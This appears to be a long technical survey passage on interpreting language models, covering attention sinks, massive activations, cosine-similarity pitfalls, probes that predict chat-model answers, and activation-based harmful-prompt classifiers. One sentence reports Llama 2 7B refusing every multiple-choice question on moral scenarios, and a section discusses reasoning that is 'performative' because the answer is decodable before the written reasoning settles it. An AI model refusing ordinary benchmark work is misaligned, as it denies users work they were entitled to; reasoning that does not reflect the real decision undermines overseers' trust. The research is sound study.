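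To connect a decoded property with behaviour, researchers need to choose a property that bears on the model's choice and check, sentence by sentence, whether the probe's result predicts the model's success better than a control probe does. *Derivational Probing* did part of this by tracking the layers in which BERT's trees form. BERT base preferred the correct verb in 984 of 1,000 agreement pairs. In its failures, the links between the main verb and its direct dependents tended to form in earlier layers than in its successes. In BERT large, which preferred the correct verb in 983 pairs, the links tended to form in later layers in the failures. The paper suggests that these links form best in a certain range of layers, but the evidence comes from only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other.

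## Attention patterns, outsized activations and vector similarity

Clark and colleagues found grammatical relations in BERT by reading its attention weights, without training a syntax probe on parsed sentences. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight as the attention head's prediction of a grammatical link. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed position. The results were less clear for other relations, such as subjects, where the best head scored 58.5% and the best fixed position 45.5%. No single head did well on all relations together.

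These scores exclude BERT's special tokens, which receive much of the attention weight. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token. If attention were spread evenly, the separator would receive about 1/64.

Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to the separator does almost nothing. The separator's own attention goes almost entirely to separators, so it does not seem to gather information about the passage. In the attention head for direct objects, non-nouns mostly attend to the separator, as if by default. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affect BERT's predictions.

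### Why softmax needs somewhere to put unused weight

Softmax weights add up to 1, so an attention head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant to the current one. For example, if a query matches none of 100 keys and every score is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.01, and the head outputs the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors.

Now suppose that training gives one token a score of 7 and a value vector close to zero. Its weight becomes

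$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + 99} \approx 0.92$$

The other 99 tokens share the remaining 8%, so the output shrinks to about a twelfth of its former size. If a matching token appears with a score of 12, it takes more than 99% of the weight and the attention head works normally.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave this explanation for a pattern in decoders, where much of the attention goes to the first few tokens whatever they mean, and named these tokens attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One attention head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token at the start of the input. The value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest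 for the BOS token.

To measure sinks, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, averaged the weight that the first token receives from all $T$ positions:

$$\bar\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}$$

An attention head has a sink if this average exceeds a threshold. With a strict threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model. Post-training changes these percentages little. With a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99.0% of the attention heads in base Llama 3 8B and 98.9% in its chat version. The largest change among four pairs of base and chat models was in Mistral 7B, from 97.5% to 88.3%.

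### Why the causal mask favours the first position

In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so only it can serve as a sink for the whole text. It is also unusually stable because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, no other token updates it through attention.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the position or the meaning of the first tokens matters. When Llama 2 13B could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When it could attend to the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, its perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

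The position of the attention sink depends on the mask. When Gu and colleagues trained a model whose first few tokens could attend to one another in both directions, the sink appeared among those tokens instead of always on the first. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar shift in GPT-2 after removing the causal mask for the first ten tokens. BERT's tokens can all attend to one another, so its attention pattern favors no position in this way. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT's separator token may attract attention because it is always present and never masked.

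The requirement that attention weights add up to 1 also contributes to sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of attention heads with sinks fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, sinks returned when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to 1. But softmax cannot be the whole explanation. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the computation of Falcon-Mamba 7B, a recurrent model, as weights between tokens and finds that the first token dominates there too.

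### Grammatical attention heads and attention as explanation

The evidence from decoders is weaker for the grammatical attention heads. Gemma's apostrophe head shows that an attention head in a decoder can have a specific function, but it responds to a particular token, not to a grammatical relation. The causal mask also rules out some of BERT's attention patterns. In BERT, "the" attends forward to its noun and a subject usually attends forward to its verb, but in a decoder the later word has to attend back to the earlier one. BERT's head for direct objects could work unchanged, because in English they usually follow the verbs they attend to.

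Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how the term is defined, and that the alternative weights did poorly in a further test.

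Both papers concern older recurrent networks, but attention sinks are another reason to be cautious about interpreting attention weights in decoders. In the softmax example, the token with 92% of the weight contributes almost nothing, because its value vector is close to zero. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector gives a better estimate of how much a token contributes.

### The narrow cone and a few large dimensions

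The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If word vectors pointed in all directions evenly, randomly chosen pairs would average about 0. Ethayarajh found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer. Vectors in BERT and ELMo were also unevenly spread, to different degrees. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average from that layer's other similarity scores. After this correction, words from the same sentence were more alike than random words in BERT, but not in GPT-2.

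Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calculated these contributions for four models. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension out of 768 contributed 88% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions contributed 97%. When that one dimension was removed from BERT, the new cosines between word pairs explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. The cone therefore lies along a few axes and is weak evidence about the rest of the space.

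*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) traced BERT's large dimensions to the layer normalisation at the end of each layer. This step standardises the numbers within a vector, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT base, the scales and biases of dimensions 308 and 381 are unusually large, and up to 95% of tokens have abnormal values there. Setting these scales and biases, 48 parameters in all, to zero made the vector space relatively uniform but raised the loss on masked tokens from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 other parameters raised it only to 2.31.

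Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that removing the dominant dimensions from the last layer of GPT-2 barely changed its predictions. This is compatible with Kovaleva and colleagues' result because they disabled the dimensions in every layer, and because the mismatch between cosine similarity and behaviour was smaller in BERT. A dimension's share of the cosine similarity therefore does not reliably indicate its importance for the model.

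### Massive activations in decoders

The most extreme values in decoders are confined to a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using "activation" to mean a single number in a vector. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median activation had a magnitude of 0.2. The massive activations occurred in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In the chat version, they occurred at the same kinds of position. Decoders can also have dimensions with large values across many tokens, but in Llama 2 7B and 13B these were not the dimensions that contained massive activations.

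The values of massive activations hardly depend on the input. In Llama 2 7B, setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their mean values left it at 68.94%. They therefore act as constants that the model needs.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how these constants produce sinks. Because the first token attends only to itself, early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies, adding huge values in a few dimensions. The residual stream carries these values forward until a late block cancels them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dimension of the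 amplifying block's input controls whether the huge values appear.

Before each attention block, many decoders normalise the vector $h$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If a vector has 4,096 numbers, one of them 2,000 and the rest 0.2 in size, normalisation changes the large number to about 64 and shrinks the others to about 0.006. Without the large number, the others would become 1. Almost everything specific to the token disappears, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt and queries can learn to match it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports an order of events that fits this account: massive activations appear before the attention sink in GPT-2 and Pythia, and in the same layer as the sink in Llama.

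*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations make representations less diverse, which may contribute to the entropy drop in middle layers.

### Models that avoid them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in the style of Llama, changing one design choice at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Attention heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
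| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks persist without massive activations in the second and third rows, and very large activations occur with few sinks in the last row. The gate, which can directly reduce an attention head's output, removes most of the sinks and most of the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 by giving each attention head its own learned key and value vectors as an explicit bias.

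Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much information. They found that changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected other tokens' activations much more without the BOS token. They suggest that sinks may be necessary for learning from long contexts. The gated model is evidence against that suggestion, because it predicted text equally well with few sinks. But a gate can also limit mixing, and the test used ordinary sentences, so the result does not refute the rest of their argument.

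### One large dimension in a cosine

Take two vectors whose first dimension is 100:

$$u = (100, 3, 4), \qquad v = (100, 4, -3)$$

The vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 10,000 / 10,025 = 0.998, even though they are orthogonal in the last two dimensions, where 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Removing the first dimension reduces the cosine to 0.

Standardising each dimension, which Bouwens did by default before probing, avoids having to choose which dimensions to remove. Suppose that over a large sample of tokens the first dimension has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and the others each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations gives (0, 0.75, 1) and (0, 1, −0.75), whose cosine similarity is again 0.

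Subtracting the mean may not be enough. Suppose the first dimension varies widely, with a standard deviation of 20, and its values are 120 in $u$ and 140 in $v$. Subtracting the mean leaves 20 and 40, and the cosine is still 0.96. Also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation reduces the cosine to 0.53. The first dimension still contributes to the cosine but no longer dominates it. Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in the last layer of GPT-2, where subtracting the mean did not help.

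### Rules for analysing activations

Massive activations can distort standardisation. If one token in 100 has a value of 2,000 in some dimension and the rest are close to 0, the standard deviation is about 199, and dividing by it nearly erases the differences among the other 99 tokens. Researchers should therefore exclude the affected positions before standardising. They should also do this before averaging over a text, because one value of 2,000 in a ten-token sentence adds 200 to the average, which makes unrelated sentences look alike.

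Massive activations are not always at the first token, or only there, so excluding that token may not be enough. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that the massive activation in Mistral 7B can occur at the first full stop, and moves to the start when a BOS token is present. Searching for the values directly is safer. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Storing activations in the 16-bit format float16 can also cause errors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some values in Gemma 3 exceed the format's range and become infinite.

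Tokens excluded from an analysis should stay in the model's input. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a BOS token always in first position. When they left the token out at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. For attention maps, researchers should keep the sink in the computation but leave it out when ranking the other tokens. They should also report how much weight those tokens received, since the top-ranked word may have only 1%.

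Several of the BERT-era similarity results cannot be compared directly with results from decoders:

- Average cosines between random words mostly reflect a few large dimensions, which differ from model to model. A higher average in a decoder does not show that it distinguishes words less well.
- The similarity of a word to itself in different contexts has the same problem. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the dominant dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them. Subtracting a layer's average cosine does not solve this, because the same dimensions also determine which pairs look similar.
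- Distances and vector lengths depend on where the model normalises. BERT normalises at the end of each layer, whereas the residual stream of most decoders can contain values thousands of times larger at one token than at the next.
- A decline in the upper layers may come from the measure. After standardisation, the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other models matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, or better.

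## Reading a decision when the output is generated text

When an encoder classifier labels the battery review as negative, it makes the decision in one place. With two labels, it outputs "negative" exactly when

$$(w_{\text{neg}} - w_{\text{pos}})\cdot C > 0$$

where $C$ is the final CLS vector, and $w_{\text{neg}}$ and $w_{\text{pos}}$ are the output layer's rows for the two labels. A linear probe trained on $C$ to predict the classifier's label has the same form as the rule that produces the label. A chat model's output layer has no row for the label "negative", only rows for tokens, and the model applies it again for every token of the reply.

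### Defining the behaviour

The probability of a reply $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

One random draw can therefore change the rest of the reply. To talk about the model's verdict on a review, a researcher first needs a rule $g$ that sorts whole replies into categories, such as positive, negative and no answer. The probability of a verdict $c$ is then the total probability of all the replies in that category:

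$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,g(y)=c} p(y \mid x)$$

There are far too many possible replies to add up. Researchers can sample some and grade them, or compare the probabilities of two answer words as the first token:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Negative} \mid x)}{p(\text{Positive} \mid x)}$$

These log-odds are the closest equivalent to BERT's output layer, because they are a linear function of one activation, the final one before the reply. But they can favour a different answer from the one the model usually gives. Suppose the first token is "Negative" with probability 0.10, "Positive" with 0.20 and "That" with 0.70, and that 90% of the replies starting with "That" label the review negative. The log-odds are −0.69, which favours "positive", but the model labels the review negative 73% of the time.

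*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the option in the written reply for six chat models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 13.2% with Llama 2 70B and 9.0% with Mixtral. Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios. These models are old, and the mismatch was much smaller in the larger ones, so the percentages may not apply to current models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than the most probable letter was.

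Grading the full reply also introduces errors. Simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies to opinion surveys, while a language model fine-tuned for this identified it in 99%. A probe trained on the string-matching labels would have learned many of their errors.

### Filling a blank and answering a question

Early tests of BERT's factual knowledge avoided these choices by asking for a single token. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which turns facts into statements with a blank, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]". In the paper, a model counts as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank correctly. BERT's usual output layer, applied at the masked position, has to rank the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

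On facts from Wikidata covering 41 relations, BERT large scored 32.3%, compared with 22.0% for always guessing the most frequent answer for each relation. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. The right word was among its top ten predictions about 60% of the time, so the activation often contained more information about the answer than the top prediction showed.

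The test format affects these scores. Petroni and colleagues used only one-token answers, because generating longer ones would have required extra settings. They wrote one template per relation and found that other wordings sometimes worked better, so they call the results a lower bound. BERT large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", which did not match the expected "dog".

When a chat model answers a question such as where Dante was born, a grader can accept any correct wording, including answers of several tokens. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the fact and still process the question incorrectly or generate a refusal.

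An encoder also has an advantage on fill-in-the-blank prompts when useful words follow the blank, as in "Paul Toungui is a [MASK] by profession". Asking a question avoids this problem because everything relevant comes before the answer.

Even a correct completion may reflect little more than word association. Petroni and colleagues note that BERT could have learned which names occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested BERT by adding a negation or a misleading word to statements, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". Its subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, describes the kind of error the tests were meant to reveal.

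### Measuring probabilities and asking for judgments

Researchers who study grammar can also choose between reading a model's probabilities and asking it a question. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method checks whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The prompting method quotes the fragment, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of the same two words as answers.

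Across four tasks and six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, measuring token probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The two methods agreed less as the prompts and tasks moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to one of these prompts does not establish that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They could not test OpenAI's chat models because the company did not provide those models' token probabilities.

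Comparing sentence probabilities no longer beats prompting in every chat model. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, but also gave a book to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Comparing probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the smaller ones. In the three larger Gemma 4 models, however, asking the model which of two sentences was better worked much better than comparing their probabilities.

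Pasternak suggests that models rarely write emphasised words unprompted, so the probability of a sentence containing one partly reflects its unusual style. When he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols around the emphasised word, direct measurement lost proportionally more accuracy than the two-sentence question did, as this explanation predicts. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different kind of inference and found no consistent advantage for either method.

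A probe can therefore match a chat model's probabilities but not its answers, or the reverse. Saying that a probe "predicts behaviour" is incomplete without saying which of the two it predicts.

### Predicting success before the reply begins

For maths and coding problems, a program can check whether a reply is right. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict the result of this check from activations at the last chat-template tokens before the reply. The label depends on how the researcher defines success. Suppose the right answer is 12 and five sampled replies give 15, 15, 12, 15 and 12. The success rate is 40%, the majority answer is wrong, and at least one answer is right. Lugoloobi and colleagues used all three definitions, as well as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

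The probes were compared with two baselines that use only the text of the problem. One is a linear model of word frequencies, weighted by TF-IDF so that words found in few problems count more. The other uses only the number of words. If a baseline does as well as a probe, the probe may be detecting the topic or length of the problem.

The table shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give 0.5. The maths scores are averages over three datasets, and "majority" and "any" refer to five sampled replies.

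| Model | Task and measure | Linear probe | MLP probe | Word frequency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Maths, greedy | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Maths, majority | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Maths, greedy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Maths, majority | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths, greedy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
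| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths, majority | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | Maths, majority | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | Maths, majority | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | Maths, majority | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Code, any | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Code, any | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
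| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Code, any | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A baseline beats the linear probe in two rows. For Qwen2.5 1.5B with greedy decoding, length scores 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B on code, word frequency scores 0.83 and the linear probe 0.81. Both baselines also beat the MLP probe for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, word frequency scores 0.840 and the linear probe 0.765 for the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a gap that isn't visible in the maths averages. On code, the linear probe leads word frequency by only 0.05 to 0.06 for the two Qwen2.5-Coder models, so the wording of the problems could account for much of the probe's score of about 0.90.

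Lugoloobi and colleagues report that linear probes get worse as GPT-OSS reasons for longer, with scores falling from 0.78 to 0.64. The fall comes mostly from AIME, where the probe's score dropped from 0.731 to 0.375. That score is very unreliable because AIME has only 30 problems and the model failed just two of them at high effort. On the much larger MATH set, the linear probe scored about 0.85 at every effort level. Better evidence for a decline comes from nearly 3,000 problems from another school competition, where AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691.

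Those problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted these human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but their correlations with the model's own success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64. Word frequency alone reached 0.72 to 0.74 for the human ratings and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate, where the probes led by 0.15 to 0.19. The activations therefore contain some information about the model's chances of success that simple features of the text do not capture.

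Predicting that a reply will be right does not reveal what it will say. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) instead looks for the answer itself, yes or no, at the last prompt token before the reasoning. It averages the activations for each eventual answer and takes the difference as the probe's direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new prompt is the cosine between its activation and $w$. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly decoded whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had generated any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction used for decoding changed its choice in 7% to 79% of examples.

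### Decoding the answer during the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can also ask when the final answer becomes decodable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They trained an attention probe on activations from one layer to predict which of the four options the model would choose. The probe learns how much weight to give each token's activation and combines the activations up to the current point. During training, they cut the reasoning off at random points so that the probe would work at any length.

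For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions in the reasoning. A linear probe on one token's activation reached only 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. In BERT, the CLS token gives a classifier a fixed position to read from. In DeepSeek-R1, information about the answer seems to be clear at some tokens and absent at others, so a probe has to find the right tokens.

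Boppana and colleagues used two other methods. In the first, forced answering, they interrupted the reasoning and made the model choose an option at once. In the second, they gave the unfinished text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the option the first model was heading for or reply "N/A".

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose, where zero means they rose equally fast. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Among smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, average probe accuracy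 on MMLU rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion.

The researchers call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", meaning the model goes on writing as if it were undecided. Two features of the experiment weaken that interpretation. First, the researchers prompted Gemini to be cautious and prefer "N/A" when in doubt, which delays its predictions. Second, when a model answers most questions correctly, its final answer is usually the correct option. A probe may therefore be detecting which option the model's knowledge supports before the model has settled on one. Forced answering has the same ambiguity, since an early guess that matches the final answer need not be a final decision.

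The contrast between datasets is better supported. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, which could explain a lower score there. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same pattern. The probes were also accurate enough to shorten replies. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut the number of tokens on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

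Another possible reason some probes succeed is that the model is simply about to write the answer's name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. In replies that ended with the right answer, they took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5 4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Accuracy in decoding the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before.

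Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from the first experiment, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed because one of the probes did not train reliably. The task plausibly caused the difference, because a probe could not decode the puzzles' answers before the reasoning began, whereas many MMLU questions mainly require recall. That would fit the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in DeepSeek-R1.

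A model's decision about what to do can also become decodable only late in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Up to three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a text-only baseline (0.631). It reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the written reasoning may already have contained the decision.

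### A classifier attached to a chat model

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) restored a label output by training small classifiers on activations that a chat model already computes when it reads a user's prompt. The classifiers check whether the prompt is harmful, a task for which companies often run a separate model. The main chat model, Llama 3.2 3B, stayed frozen.

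BERT's output layer uses one vector from the last layer, but these classifiers use every token in every layer. They first combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the resulting layer vectors. One version gives each vector $h_i$ a score and takes a weighted average:

$$s_i = \tanh(w^\top h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

A linear output layer turns the final $v$ into label scores. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, one vector can get at most about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another, so this gate cannot put most of its weight on one token in a long prompt. The gates have only about 92,000 weights in total. A more flexible version uses several attention heads and up to 35 million weights.

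The table compares them with a classifier that uses the model's scores for the first token of the reply (MULI), two fine-tuned encoders, and Llama asked to give the label after step-by-step reasoning. The two safety columns show F1 and the other three show accuracy.

| Method | ToxicChat (safety) | WildGuardMix (safety) | IMDB (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 69.2 |
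| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| Several attention heads | 84.5 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 87.7 |
| MULI | 77.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 93.2 | 64.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | – | – | 95.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa large | – | – | 94.3 | 96.0 | 84.2 |
| Asking Llama | – | – | 91.5 | 93.1 | 56.1 |

The best version roughly matches the fine-tuned encoders. On WildGuardMix, it also comes close to WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model that scored 88.9. Using this version raised the average time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, while running even the smallest separate safety model first took 88 milliseconds. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, F1 fell from 84.5 to 72.9, so part of what it learns is specific to one dataset.

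On ToxicChat, the gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for prompts it classified as toxic. This supports using several layers, but the weights only describe what helps the added classifier, so they do not show that the model identifies toxicity in those layers. On Emotion, the classifier learned from thousands of examples how the dataset separates the emotions, which the prompt could not fully convey. The large gap on that dataset therefore does not show that Llama had identified the right label and failed to output it. The main comparisons also lack a word-frequency baseline, which would show how much of the safety score depends on telltale words.

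These classifiers are the closest successors to the encoder classifier, but their labels describe the user's prompt. An encoder classifier's label is the model's output, so explaining the label explains what the model did. A chat model computes its reply separately from the added classifier's label. If a user asks for help writing a threat, the classifier can correctly flag the prompt as toxic whether the chat model refuses, complies or misunderstands the request.

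## Testing whether a decoded property is used

To test whether a model uses a decoded property, researchers who studied BERT mostly removed the property and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Those who study chat models more often add the property and examine what the model writes.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Let $w$ be the direction a probe has found for some property. Erasure subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$, and steering adds a multiple of $w$:

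$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the direction for a plural subject is $w = (2, 1)$, so $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 5$. A sentence with a plural subject gives the activation (3, 4), and one with a singular subject gives (−1, −3). Their scores $w \cdot h$ are 10 and −5. Erasure subtracts $2w$ from the first and adds $w$ to the second, which gives (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Both now score 0, so a probe along $w$ can no longer distinguish them. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ instead adds $2w$ to each original activation, which gives (7, 6) and (3, −1), with scores of 20 and 5. Both scores are now on the plural side, but they still differ by 15.

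Erasure tests whether the model's predictions depend on the difference between singular and plural. Steering tests whether pushing the model's representations towards "plural" changes the output, which might happen even if the model normally relies on something else.

### What BERT loses when a property is erased

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because others may also predict the property. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this with a new probe on what is left until the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the final activations of BERT base, then used BERT's output layer to predict the words as usual. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

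The table shows results for words that BERT could see in its input. BERT predicted 94% of these words correctly before any removal. All columns except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
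| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries more accurately than dependency relations, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in performance after erasure (p = 0.87). They concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model later uses the information.

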